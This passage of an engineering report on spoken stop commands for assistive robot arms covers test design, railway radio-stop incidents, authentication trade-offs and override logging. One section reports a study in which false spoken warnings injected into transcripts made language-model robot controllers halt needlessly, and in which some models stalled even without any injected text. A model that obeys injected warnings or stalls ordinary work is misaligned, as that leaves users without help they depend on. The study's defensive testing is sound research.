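| Errors in the test | Trials needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Hours needed to show fewer than one false trigger a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 503 |
| 1 | 473 | 797 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,058 |

The tester has to choose a row before the test starts, because a team that repeats the 299 trials until it gets a perfect run will eventually get one, even with a detector that misses more than 1% of stops.

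A good detector can easily fail the zero-error test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, completes 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% does so about 74% of the time. A developer who wants to demonstrate a miss rate below 1% should therefore aim for a much lower true rate, or plan a longer test that allows some errors.

The calculation also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. If one person says "stop" 299 times in one room, the result applies to that person in that room. It is weak evidence of how often the command would fail for a neighbour who runs in from the hall.

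### What the published tests can support

The test of the Bangkok arm is much smaller than it looks. Sangchai and colleagues had three participants speak the arm's commands, and report an average accuracy of 97.9%. Each participant scored 12 out of 12 on "Pick up the red cube and place it on the table, execute", which has twelve words, and the totals for the other commands also match their word counts. The scores therefore seem to be counts of correctly recognised words, with each participant saying each command once.

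"Stop" scores 1 out of 1 for each participant, so the claim that the arm detected it "reliably in all trials" appears to be based on three utterances. With no misses in three trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 63%. The same is true of "Okay", the word that restarts the arm. The average accuracy doesn't narrow this uncertainty, because it comes almost entirely from the words in longer instructions.

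The test of VoiceGuard's stop detector was larger, with 20 stops and no misses, but the true miss rate could still be 13.9%. Neither project reports a false-trigger rate. Xiao and Cossovich included 20 ambiguous or undirected remarks among their test commands, but these tested how the language model sorted requests, so they can't be used to calculate one.

Sangchai and colleagues also found that the Bangkok arm, while moving, took an average of 1.41 seconds to respond to a spoken stop, with a spread of 0.14 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 35 centimetres in that time, compared with about 5 centimetres in VoiceGuard's median of 0.21 seconds. The two teams may not have started timing at the same point, but such a long delay would fit a stop that has to wait for the cloud transcription service.

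Their conclusion gives the delay as less than 1.5 seconds, which is true of the average. If the spread is a standard deviation and the delays follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of stops would take longer. They don't say how many stops they timed, so the longest delay could be considerably worse.

### A test plan

A designer can't wait for real emergencies to supply the data. At one real stop a week, 299 trials would take almost six years, so nearly all the evidence has to come from staged tests. For a spoken stop on an assistive arm, a reasonable plan could look like this:

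1. **Write down the limits.** For example, the miss rate must be below 1% for each group of users, false triggers must average fewer than one a week, and the arm must be still within half a second of the end of the word.
2. **Test the text rule.** If the machine also accepts typed commands or searches a transcript, run a fixed set of phrases through the rule after every change to the software. Include phrases that should not match, and ask a native speaker to check those in other languages.
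3. **Set the threshold.** Use one set of recordings to choose it and keep a second set for the final test. Testing on the recordings that determined the threshold would make the detector look better than it is.
4. **Test for missed stops.** Ask ten people to say "stop" 30 times each, which gives 300 trials. Vary the distance, the background noise and the loudness of the voice, and include stops shouted in the middle of a sentence or while the robot is speaking. Keep everybody out of the arm's reach and let it move during every trial, because its motors add noise.
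5. **Test for false triggers.** Run the detector for a week in each of three homes, which gives 504 hours. Keep the television, telephone calls and visitors in the test, because a silent house provides very little evidence.
6. **Repeat the tests after changes.** A new microphone, threshold or detector can change both error rates. Playing the recordings through a loudspeaker in the room makes repetition cheap and includes the microphone in the test.

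At 20 seconds per trial, the 300 stops take about 100 minutes. The result covers the ten speakers as a mixed group. A claim about people with impaired speech needs about 300 trials with such speakers, perhaps spread over several days so that they don't tire. If nearly all the misses come from one speaker, that person needs a different threshold or another way to stop the arm, even if the group passes.

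The same 300 trials can test the delay. If the arm stops moving within half a second in every trial, the result shows at 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops under those conditions are that fast, which a median delay can't show.

When testers count false triggers, they should separate misheard words such as "shop" from uses of "stop" in ordinary talk, such as a telephone call. A higher threshold or a better detector may reduce mishearings, but the designer has to decide whether the household can tolerate the halts that ordinary talk causes.

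The tests should also check what happens after a match. OpenClaw's test file is a useful model because it checks that a stop clears the queue even if cancelling the task fails, that it reaches sub-agents started by other sub-agents, and that the program discards messages sent before the stop. However, according to the help page, users should ask the agent itself to kill background processes. Stopping those apparently still depends on the model, so a test that only checked whether the word "stop" matched would miss them.

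## Stop commands from unverified sources

The direct path makes it easy for somebody to deliberately halt a machine that is working properly, because nothing on it checks who said the word. A few weeks of listening in ordinary homes can show how often a television or a telephone call triggers a spoken stop by accident, but not what happens when somebody does it on purpose. Railways have long had stop commands with the same weakness, and their experience shows the consequences of misuse and how long such commands take to replace.

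### Poland's radio-stop

Polish railway radios can send a radio-stop signal that makes every train within range brake automatically. On the night of 25 August 2023, somebody sent it without authorisation around Szczecin, in the north-west. More than 20 services ran late, according to Notes from Poland (2023), and freight traffic was halted for two hours as a precaution, according to Seznam Zprávy's *Vtip, nebo sabotáž?*. Two days later the signal stopped six trains in the north-east, and police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer. The misuse continued, and by one o'clock the following Tuesday the signal had halted 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters (2023).

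None of this required breaking into a computer system. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik, quoted by Notes from Poland, pointed out that radio-stop has no *authentication*, a check that a sender is who they claim to be. Niebezpiecznik therefore called the incidents pranks and objected to the word "cyberattack". A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The brakes respond to the signal in the same way whatever the sender's motive, and whether or not there is a real emergency.

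The network's operator said that passengers had been in no danger. According to Radio Kraków, its president said that delays to passenger trains usually ranged from under a minute to between ten and twenty minutes. Prosecutors, however, charged the two men with offences that included causing an imminent danger to traffic. Trains are built to brake hard, but a standing passenger can still fall, so both views are defensible.

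The president also defended the open design, saying that misuse was fairly common but that the system was needed and had prevented many dangerous events. A worker who notices a lorry stuck on a level crossing can stop every train nearby without knowing which one is coming or who is driving it. A needless stop delays trains by some minutes, which is far less serious than the deaths a missed stop can cause.

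Even so, the operator decided in 2023 to speed up the replacement of its analogue radios, at an estimated cost of 200 million złoty, with train companies paying much of it. By February 2026 it was also extending GSM-R, a digital radio network for railways, to about 1,500 kilometres of line. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) claims that GSM-R greatly reduces the risk of unauthorised alarms. On the Central Railway Line, one of the country's most important, contractors had begun putting up the last radio mast, according to RailwayPRO's *Poland completes installation of GSM-R on the Central Railway Line*. Testing there was scheduled to start in August 2026, according to Developing Telecoms.

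GSM-R, the safer radio, may be less effective at stopping trains. Pawlik (2018) warned in slides on the move to GSM-R that radio-stop disappears when the railway switches off its analogue radio, and that the digital emergency call is not connected to the brakes. Unless engineers have connected them since, the driver has to hear the call and then brake.

A closed network can also fail as a whole. In 2026, a fault in the same type of radio disrupted trains across southern England. Sear explains in PolicyTracker that when drivers might not receive an emergency call, the only responsible choice is to limit or stop services. Poland is therefore replacing some false stops with other interruptions, though probably fewer of them.

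### The brake link at the end of the train

Long freight trains in North America carry a device on the last car that reports to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. In July 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that the radio link between the two has weak authentication. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an attacker could send brake commands and cause a sudden stop or a brake failure. When CISA last revised the warning, in September 2025, it knew of no such attack.

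The link replaced the caboose, the crew car that used to run at the end of a train. Nobody seems to have defended its openness as a safety feature, as the Polish president defended radio-stop. The link is probably open largely because the design is old and because equipment from several manufacturers has to work together on any train.

Sear's point about dependence on radio also applies here, because the people responsible could not simply turn off the link once they knew about the flaw. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, says someone first reported the flaw to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. He found it independently in 2012. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, he and the association could not agree on a fix, partly because the association wanted proof from real trains, which would have been dangerous to provide.

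They also disagree about how serious the flaw is. Smith believes an attacker could shut down the entire national railway. A CISA official told SecurityWeek that misuse would require physical access to the tracks, deep knowledge of the protocol and special equipment, which makes widespread misuse difficult. Without a known attack, it is hard to tell who is closer to the truth.

About 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains need upgrading, and the industry expected to begin in 2026. Smith puts the cost at $7–10 billion and the time at five to seven years, according to CyberInsider. That is at least $100,000 per device, so his figure either includes much more than the devices or is too high. A quick repair is unlikely in any case, because Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says no software fix is currently planned. In August 2026, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025) still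 described the association as pursuing the replacement.

For a robot designer, the main difference between the two railway systems is what a stranger can do with them. Radio-stop can only stop trains, but the American link carries brake commands that could leave a train unable to brake, which is far worse than a needless stop. An open path on a robot should therefore accept only the safety keyword, and the keyword should trigger only the response that the designer has fixed for the controller's current state.

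That response also has to be safe to repeat. If somebody stops an arm a hundred times in an hour, the brakes must not overheat, and the arm must not back up a few centimetres each time until it hits a wall.

### Spoken warnings and four language models

A designer who worries about strangers might send "stop" through the language model after all, hoping it will recognise a false alarm. Steinberg and Gal, at the University of Haifa, gave a simulated home robot false warnings, which test whether a model can do this. Their April 2026 report covers the models Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

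In each trial, the model had a task, such as fetching a baby's bottle, when a false warning appeared in the transcript of nearby speech. The model then chose one of 25 functions, which included continuing the task, stopping, alerting a human or just acknowledging the warning.

The researchers repeated this with seven versions of the prompt. The table shows the results, averaged over the four models, for the five phrases that caused the most halts. The right-hand column counts every response that interrupted the task, including hard stops, false alerts and acknowledgements.

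| What the prompt told the model | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Treat audio as trustworthy (baseline) | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, but don't stop | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
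| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The prompt to distrust audio also suppressed responses to real hazards, with every model responding to less than 7% of them. GPT-5-Nano resisted false warnings best with this prompt, halting for 1.7% of them, but it responded to only 0.6% of the real hazards.

Other disruptions also replaced many of the suppressed halts. When told to distrust audio, Qwen3-VL halted in only 10% of trials but disrupted the task in 98%, mostly by acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its work. It often stalled even without an inserted phrase, and the phrases added only 31.5 percentage points to the disruption rate.

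The prompt about registered voices failed because the model receives text, which doesn't identify the speaker. Qwen3-VL even halted more often with this prompt (94%) than with the baseline (84%).

Steinberg and Gal also tested a setup in which other software identifies the speaker and labels the inserted phrase as coming from an unknown person. Across all fifteen phrases and seven prompts, the average rate of hard stops was 9.7% without the label and about 9% with it. With the label, InternVL3.5 halted less than half as often, but Gemini and Qwen3-VL halted slightly more. A designer who wants a robot to treat unknown speakers differently has to enforce this with a conventional program, because the label may not change a model's response.

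Two of the models halted more often when false warnings were repeated, whereas people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. In four-turn conversations with the baseline prompt, Qwen3-VL halted in 87.0% of the turns with a false warning, compared with 28.2% for isolated decisions. For InternVL3.5, the rates were 78.2% and 17.6%. Removing the safety training from Qwen3-VL didn't help either. The altered version halted at almost the same rate (14.5% against 13.8%) and was disruptive most of the time even when left alone.

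Even the lowest halt rates in the study are a concern. When the transcript reported a hand caught in the mechanism, the models halted in an average of 4.0% of trials across all seven prompts. Ignoring the report was correct, because the simulation contained no trapped hand. But if a real hand were caught behind the arm, out of the camera's view, the model would receive much the same words and picture, and might ignore that report too.

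Sending a "stop" command through a model does not verify its source, because the model has no evidence about who spoke. How often the model halts depends heavily on the assumptions in its prompt.

The study was a simulation and tested only defences written into a prompt, so it does not show how well voice checks in the speech software, hard-wired interlocks or separate classifiers would work.

The study also does not show that the direct path resists misuse. A keyword detector would probably halt on almost every inserted phrase containing "stop". A stranger can interrupt either design, but only the direct path also halts reliably in a real emergency.

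The risk from a stranger's stop command depends on where the stranger is. Steinberg and Gal concede that somebody close enough to be heard could also unplug the robot or stand in its way. They are more concerned about an intruder in a cloud transcription service, who could insert a phrase for every robot that uses the service. Radio-stop has a similar weakness because one sender can halt every train within range. Running the stop detector on the machine itself limits the effect of a stranger's command to one room.

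### Authentication against availability

Engineers traditionally separate *safety*, which deals with accidents and random faults, from *security*, which deals with deliberate attacks. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From bits to atoms* that robots need a joint analysis because accidents and attacks often have the same consequences. In their example, a laser scanner fails to detect an obstacle, either because somebody has aimed a laser at the scanner or because of an unlucky reflection. A spoken stop command is similar, since the controller can't distinguish whether it came from a prankster or a radio drama.

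Security engineers want to authenticate every command, while safety engineers want "stop" to work whenever somebody needs it. The usual guidance for industrial control systems, such as the international standard IEC 62443-3-3 and the American guide NIST SP 800-82, is that identity checks must not interfere with emergency actions. A system can still require authentication, for instance by having workers log in at the start of a shift so that they can later press a stop key without entering a password.

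A check that comes before the halt is worth having only if it rejects very few real stops. The penalties assigned earlier to "stop" were 5 for a needless halt and 10,000 for a missed stop. Suppose that an arm receives 133 false stops for every real one, and that a check catches 90% of the false ones. The check avoids 133 × 0.9 × 5, or about 600, in penalties for each real stop, so it must reject less than 6% of the real ones to be worthwhile, and less than that if it also causes a delay. With nine false stops for every real one, the limit is 0.4%.

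The same calculation gives a strange answer during an attack. If somebody plays 2,000 false stops for every real one, the check saves 9,000, so it would be worthwhile even if it rejected nearly 90% of real stops. Taken literally, this means that a stranger who misuses the stop command often enough can give a designer reason to add a check that blocks most real stops.

The calculation is wrong because it assumes the arm keeps working throughout. Someone could instead leave the arm off until they find the source of the false stops. That reduces output somewhat, but a person beside the arm doesn't need to stop it while it is off.

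### What each check costs a real stop

Designers can place each of the usual remedies before the halt, where it may block someone who needs help, or use it in a way that avoids this risk.

| Check before the halt | What it keeps out | What it costs a real stop | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | Unknown voices | Rejects visitors and some frightened users | Commands that start a movement |
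| A microphone worn by the user | Most sound from elsewhere | May miss anybody farther away | An additional microphone, with a lower threshold |
| A second sensor that has to agree | Claims that the sensor contradicts | Rejects emergencies that the sensor can't register | An additional trigger for the halt |
| A limit on stops | Floods of false stops | Ignores a real stop once somebody has used up the limit | A limit on restarts |

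Speaker verification compares the voice that says "stop" with stored recordings of the people allowed to say it. One syllable gives it little to compare, and shouting changes a voice, so a registered user may fail the check in an emergency.

Suppose that verification rejects 10% of the registered user's shouted stops, and that one real stop in five comes from an unregistered person. The arm then ignores all the stops from unregistered people and a tenth of the user's, or 28% of real stops (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). These rates are invented, but even a program that identified every voice correctly would ignore the 20% from unregistered people, and it would accept a recording of the user.

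Speaker verification is much more useful for a command like "bring me the cup" than for a stop command. If the system wrongly rejects the user, they only have to repeat the request. Verification can keep a visiting child or a television from setting the arm moving, and the system has time to ask for another sentence if one isn't enough to verify the speaker.

A trusted microphone on the user's collar picks up the user's voice much better than the television. Somebody can pair it with the controller in the morning, so authentication takes no time in an emergency. But it may not pick up a neighbour who shouts from the doorway, and it won't work if its battery is flat.

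The arm can use a collar microphone together with a microphone in the room. The collar microphone can have a lower threshold than the room microphone because it picks up few false stop commands. If the collar microphone stops sending, the controller should halt the arm, as it would for any other lost check-in.

Steinberg and Gal found fewer hard stops, about 3% on average, when the operator typed instructions over a separate trusted channel. The paper is slightly inconsistent about where they inserted the safety phrases in this arrangement, so the comparison with the spoken arrangements is weak.

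Being close to the machine can also be enough to authorize a stop, as it is with the red emergency stop button. If a microphone picks up only the space around a robot arm, nearly the same rule applies to voices, and a bystander's stop command is accepted.

A typed stop sent over a network could come from anywhere, and the sender may not be able to see the machine. Requiring a login for these stops is reasonable, as long as people log in before the machine starts to move. Anybody in the room can still stop the machine by pressing the button or saying the stop word.

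Some designers would let the arm halt only if a camera or force sensor confirms that something is wrong. Suppose the keyword detector misses 3% of stop commands, the force sensor misses 20% of trapped hands, and these failures are unrelated. If the arm needs both signals to halt, it misses about 22% of these emergencies (1 − 0.97 × 0.8), compared with 0.6% (0.03 × 0.2) if either signal is enough.

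The Haifa results suggest another problem when a language model makes the comparison. The prompt to check claims against the camera image raised InternVL3.5's hard stops from 45% to 71%, although the images showed no hazard. The models responded less to claims that a camera can test. Across all models and prompts, a false report of a spill caused a hard stop in 2.4% of trials, compared with 10.9% for a false report of an overheating motor, which no camera could confirm or rule out. A temperature sensor would show whether the motor was overheating, without any model.

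People also shout "stop" about problems that no sensor was installed to detect, such as an arm that is about to knock over a lamp or is holding the wrong bottle of pills. Requiring confirmation before the machine stops gives up the main advantage of having people nearby.

Limiting the number of stops has a worse fault than waiting for repeated warnings. If an arm ignores every stop after the third in a minute, three false stops will make it ignore a real one that follows within that minute. Anyone could deliberately disable the command this way.

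A limit on restarts avoids this. For example, after three spoken stops in ten minutes, the arm could refuse an ordinary reset until somebody has come to look for the cause. Every stop would still work, and the inspection would be worthwhile even if all three stops were genuine.

Another weakness of counting warnings is that several may come from one source. The models in the Haifa study tended to treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, even though all had entered through the same audio channel. A program that counts should count microphones or sensors that different causes can set off, and should use the count only to decide how thorough an inspection to make.

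### Halt first, check the source before the restart

A false alarm got through on Taiwan's high-speed railway even though the alarm system used authentication. At 11:23 pm on 5 April 2026, the control centre received an alarm that appeared to come from a maintenance worker's radio, and three trains made emergency stops. Normal service resumed at 11:43 pm after inspections. The control centre tried to contact the sender only afterwards and received contradictory answers, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Prosecutors are investigating a 23-year-old student, who was released on bail.

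Futurism's *College Kid Shuts Down High Speed Trains With a Laptop* reports that the alarm stopped four trains after passing seven layers of verification. The railway had reportedly not changed a set of cryptographic keys in 19 years. Authentication needs upkeep like any other safety equipment. The transport ministry has since promised a report on how to protect railway radio better, according to Security Affairs' *Taiwan High-Speed Rail Emergency Braking Hack*. The student says he pressed the button by accident while the radio was in his pocket. Whether or not this is true, a genuine radio could also send an alarm by accident, so authentication can't show that an alarm is intended.

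The railway lost about twenty minutes, the same as if a worker had pressed the wrong button. A real alarm would have stopped the trains just as fast. Halting the machine at once and having people investigate the source before it moves again is the only remedy considered here that does not weaken a real stop command.

For an arm at home, the check can be short. Before resetting the arm, the person asks whether anyone present said "stop". If nobody did, they look for a television, telephone or other device that might have played the word. It helps if the controller shows which microphone picked up the word and whether the voice resembled a registered one.

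The person resetting the arm must not shorten the inspection just because the voice was unfamiliar. "Unverified" means only that nobody knows who spoke, and the speaker may have been right. The usual reset rules therefore apply to every stop, including those that look like pranks. If the person resetting the arm can't find the source of the command but can see that everyone is clear, they don't need to leave the arm off all day because of one unexplained stop.

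A persistent attacker can still keep the arm idle when stops are checked afterwards. If each check takes two minutes, thirty false stops an hour are enough to do this. In a warehouse this means lost output, but somebody who can't drink without the arm could go an afternoon without water. The harm of a needless halt is then far above 5, and the household may be tempted to switch off the spoken stop.

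It would be better to change how the arm runs until somebody finds the source. A caregiver could operate it with an enabling switch, so the user gets the drink and the arm still halts as soon as the caregiver lets go. If no caregiver is available, the user needs a way to call for help that doesn't involve the arm.

### A visitor sees a trapped hand

Suppose a friend visits a woman who uses an assistive arm. He has never spoken to the arm, and nobody has registered his voice. As the arm reaches for a cup, it begins to press the woman's hand against the edge of the table. She gasps and can't speak. Her friend, standing three metres away, shouts "Stop!"

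Speaker verification, working correctly, would make the arm ignore him. A microphone on the woman's collar might not pick up his shout. The wrist camera faces the cup, so a rule that requires the camera to confirm the danger would stop the arm too late. A force sensor could confirm it, but an arm with a working force sensor should have stopped before he shouted.

A rule that requires three warnings would eventually stop the machine, but it could be too late to prevent an injury. Suppose a robot arm is closing on a woman's hand at 2 centimetres per second when a man starts shouting "stop". If the arm responds to the first "stop", it halts about 0.6 seconds after he begins to shout, having moved another 1.2 centimetres. If it responds only to the third, which comes 1.2 seconds later, it moves about 3.6 centimetres, more than the thickness of a finger, which is less than 2 centimetres.

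With direct execution, the arm halts on the speaker's first word. The controller registers the contact and moves the arm back over the last few centimetres of its path, as it would for anybody. All of this happens before anyone has verified anything.

He could have been wrong. A friend who has never seen the arm at work might think it is attacking her when it is only steadying her wrist. But the arm loses 10,000 when it ignores an unknown voice that is right and only 5 when it obeys one that is wrong, so obeying is better unless fewer than about one in 2,000 such stops are justified. Crane operators likewise obey a stop signal from anyone on the site.

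If the friend shouts "Hey, her hand!" instead, the model is the backup for stopping the machine, so the designer should not tell it to ignore strangers.

He has the authority only to stop the arm. He isn't familiar with it and can't tell from where he is standing whether her sleeve is still caught in the gripper, so if he says "okay, carry on", the arm should do nothing. The woman can reset it with her own switch once her hand is free, or she can ask him to call her caregiver.

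## Recording each override

The software that interprets commands and plans tasks usually also does the logging. A stop command that bypasses this software leaves no log entry, so a designer who adds a direct path can easily end up with no record of its use.

VoiceGuard may have this gap. Its dispatcher logs every packet and its outcome, and each packet includes a transcript for later audits. But "stop" never becomes a packet, and Xiao and Cossovich don't mention a separate log for it. If there is none, a delivery that the user interrupted could look in the log much like one that failed because the gripper missed the cup. If the dispatcher rejected a later request because of an active interruption, an auditor could tell that somebody had stopped the arm, but not who or why.

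The same could happen with the Bangkok arm of Sangchai and colleagues. Neither "STOP" nor "OKAY" reaches its planner, so a log kept in the planner would contain neither word.

The detector and the controller therefore have to write their own log entries. The entries for one use of the direct path form an *override record*.

### The fields of the record

The table uses the example of the visitor who shouted "Stop!" when an assistive arm pressed his friend's hand against a tabletop. The values are illustrative.

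| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | Is a record missing? | 212 |
| Start and end of the sound | When did the person ask? | 14:32:07.200 to 14:32:07.600 |
| Detection | How long did recognition take? | 14:32:07.690 |
| Dispatch and receipt | Did the message reach the controller promptly? | Sent 14:32:07.692, received 14:32:07.697 |
| Standstill | How long did the arm keep moving? | 14:32:07.810 |
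| Clock error | How precisely can one compare times from the two computers? | 4 ms at most |
| Matched phrase and score | What did the detector match, and how closely? | "stop", 0.41 |
| Threshold and detector version | Would another setting have given another result? | 0.30, version 2.3 |
| Microphone or channel | Where did the signal come in? | Room microphone (the collar microphone found no match) |
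| Speaker | Who did the speaker appear to be, and did anything check this? | Unknown; a check after the halt matched no registered voice |
| State before | What was the arm doing? | Reaching at 20 mm/s, gripper empty, wrist force 6 newtons, automatic stop set to 60 |
| Action taken | Which fixed response ran? | Contact response: stopped, backed off 30 mm, cut motor power |
| State after | Did the arm reach a safe state? | Stationary and latched, wrist force 0 after a peak of 21 newtons |
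| Interrupted task | Which entry in the model path's log belongs to this stop? | Packet 118, "bring the cup up so I can drink" |
| Reset | Who reset the arm, when and why? | User's head switch, 14:36:40, "person caught"; caregiver's note added at 18:05 |

For a typed stop, the exact text and its time of arrival replace the sound, and the account that sent it replaces the voice.

Someone who wasn't there can reconstruct most of the event from this record. The arm was reaching for a cup and had begun to press on something when an unregistered person in the room said "stop". The arm moved for another 0.61 seconds, about 12 millimetres, and then backed off by 3 centimetres. Four and a half minutes later, the user reset it with her own switch and gave the reason.

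The separate times also show where the delay arose. Of the 210 milliseconds between the end of the word and the machine stopping, detection took 90, the messages 7 and braking 113, so a faster connection would have saved almost no time.

The score was only 0.41, so if the household had raised the threshold to 0.50 to reduce false triggers, the visitor's command would not have stopped the arm.

The force readings suggest that he was right to shout. The force rose by 15 newtons in 0.61 seconds, and at that rate it would have reached the limit at which the arm stops by itself 1.6 seconds later. The manufacturer may want to lower that limit. The sensor can't distinguish a hand from the edge of a table, so the evidence that somebody was caught comes from the reason given at the reset and the caregiver's note.

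Designers can easily leave out such entries because no sensor produces them. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors are not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, since many serious failures come from unclear roles or from the way people exercise oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says an organisational chart does not prove human oversight, and its list of evidence includes a named reviewer, the trigger for intervening and a record of what happened. The person who resets an arm at home could choose a reason from a short list, which takes a few seconds and works with a head switch.

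An override record exists only if the detector matched a keyword, so a missed stop command leaves no record. The detector should also log sounds that scored just below the threshold, and the controller should log every press of the emergency stop button. A press two seconds after a near match probably means somebody had already shouted "stop" and the arm had kept moving.

### Stop first, write afterwards

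The detector must never wait for the log entry to be written before sending the stop message, because the arm would keep moving in the meantime. Writing a short entry to a disk usually takes milliseconds, but it can take seconds if the disk is busy, and it fails if the disk is full.

But an entry that exists only in memory disappears in a power cut, and somebody may well pull the plug just after an accident. The following order deals with both problems:

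1. The detector sends the stop message to the controller.
2. The detector then puts a short entry with the time, phrase, score and microphone into a queue in memory. If the queue is full, it discards the entry and goes on listening.
3. A separate program writes the queued entry and orders the operating system to store it at once. Without this order, the system may hold the data in memory for many seconds.
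4. When the arm is still, the controller writes its own entry with the standstill time, the two states and the action.
5. The reset and any later notes become further entries with the same record number.

The first entry will normally survive even if the power fails a second after the shout. Each entry should end with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, so that the program can detect an entry that a power cut left half written.

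A small energy reserve covers most of the remaining gap. Suppose the logging computer uses 5 watts and needs half a second to finish writing, which takes 2.5 joules. A capacitor of *C* farads that discharges from 5 volts to 4 delivers ½*C*(5² − 4²), or 4.5*C* joules, so a 1-farad capacitor supplies 4.5 joules and leaves a reasonable margin. A laptop such as the one that runs VoiceGuard's detectors normally has a battery and needs no capacitor.

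It also helps if the detector and the controller keep their entries on separate storage. If the detector logged a stop message but the controller logged no receipt, the message was probably lost on the way. If the controller logged the receipt but no standstill, the controller or its power supply failed during the halt.

### Clocks

Calculating the delay between the word and the standstill requires times from two computers, whose clocks rarely agree. An ordinary quartz clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 seconds a day, eight times the delay in the example.

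The two computers can measure the difference by exchanging messages. The detector sends a message at time *t*₁ by its own clock. The controller receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃ by its clock, and the reply arrives at *t*₄ by the detector's clock. The controller's clock is then ahead by

((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) / 2.

Suppose the four times are 100, 254, 255 and 109 milliseconds. The controller's clock is ahead by (154 + 146) / 2, or 150 milliseconds. Without this correction, the arm's delay of 210 milliseconds would appear as 360. The messages spent a total of 8 milliseconds in transit, so the estimate can be off by at most half of that, or 4 milliseconds. A watchdog's regular check-ins can carry these times, so no separate exchange is needed.

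Within one computer, the program should measure delays with a clock that only counts upwards, because the displayed time of day can jump when the computer corrects it. Audio reaches the software in blocks, so the program has to work out when a word was spoken from its position in the block. If it used the arrival time of a one-second block, it could record the shout almost a second late, and the arm would seem to have stopped before anybody spoke.

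### Making later changes visible

After an injury, the manufacturer might want the record to show a shorter delay, and a caregiver who reset the arm without looking might want it to show a later reset time. The log should therefore be *append-only*, meaning that programs can add entries but not change or delete existing ones. Corrections are added as new entries.

Somebody with full control of the computer can get around this restriction, but a chain of hashes makes the change detectable. A *hash* is a short string calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. Each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

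*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If someone changes the standstill time in one entry, the entry's hash no longer matches the stored value, and recalculating that hash breaks the link to the next entry.

A person who controls the machine could also recalculate every later hash, or remove the last few entries without breaking any link. So the machine should send a copy of each entry to another device, such as a caregiver's computer or a server, soon after the halt. The copy also survives if the machine is stolen or burns. If sending full entries isn't acceptable, the machine can send only the latest hash, which exposes a change to any earlier entry but can't restore the original. The controller must not depend on this connection, so entries wait on the machine if the network is down.

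The chain can show that nobody altered an entry after the copy left the machine, but not that the entry was correct when it was recorded. If the clock was wrong, the entry will have the wrong time, and checking the chain won't reveal the error.

### A few seconds of sound

A short recording shows whether someone said "Stop!" or "I'll stop by at four". The fields in the table can't show this, because the detector may give both the same score. To capture the sound before the word, the computer must continuously keep the last few seconds of audio in memory, overwriting the oldest part, and save them when the detector finds a match. It should also save about two seconds after the word, to capture endings like "by at four".

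An audio clip from three seconds before the keyword match to two seconds after it is usually enough to tell what the speaker meant. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, the clip takes up 160 kilobytes, so storage isn't a problem.

Saving sound clips can invade people's privacy. In the earlier example, an arm with a low threshold had seven false triggers and one real stop in a week. Recording them would save 40 seconds of sound a week, or about 35 minutes a year, and seven of every eight clips would contain talk that wasn't meant for the arm. Visitors and care workers may not know that an ordinary word can start a recording. In some countries, recording a private conversation without consent is a crime.

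If VoiceGuard had an audio buffer that uploaded its clips, every false trigger would send household conversations to the cloud, which the wake phrase is meant to prevent.

For an arm that works in contact with people, saving the clip seems justified if everybody in the household agrees and a notice tells visitors about it. The clip should stay on the machine, encrypted, and the program should delete it after perhaps a week. If the force sensors registered contact or the person who resets the arm reports an injury, the program should keep the clip until somebody has finished investigating. The case for recording is much weaker for a machine that can't hurt anybody, since its clips would only help to reduce a nuisance.

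The program stores each clip in a separate file and puts only the clip's hash into the log entry, so deleting a clip doesn't break the chain of hashes. Names can be handled the same way. The entry contains a code such as "caregiver B", and a separate, editable list links the code to a person.

Where nobody may store audio, the record can still keep:

- the detector's score over the seconds around the match, which can show whether one clear word or a long noise caused it
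- the loudness, in steps of a tenth of a second
- the microphone and the result of any voice check
- an answer, chosen at the reset, to whether the sound was a command, ordinary talk, a device or unknown

The last item replaces most of what the recording would have provided. The person who resets the arm should ask whether anybody said "stop" in any case, and recording the answer takes only one more press of a switch. But people forget or misreport what they said, especially after an accident. A transcript is a poor compromise because it reveals nearly as much of the conversation as the clip. It is better to save only the matched word, which is less than half a second of sound. A listener can then tell "shop" from "stop", but not whether the speaker was on the telephone.

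### What European law requires

The main European law on such records is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

The second law is the AI Act, which regulates AI systems generally and puts its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both laws on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties and stopped them from applying directly to machinery.

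| Source of the duty | What to record or provide | How long to keep it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9 | The installed safety software, and evidence of changes to software or settings | No period given | 20 January 2027 |
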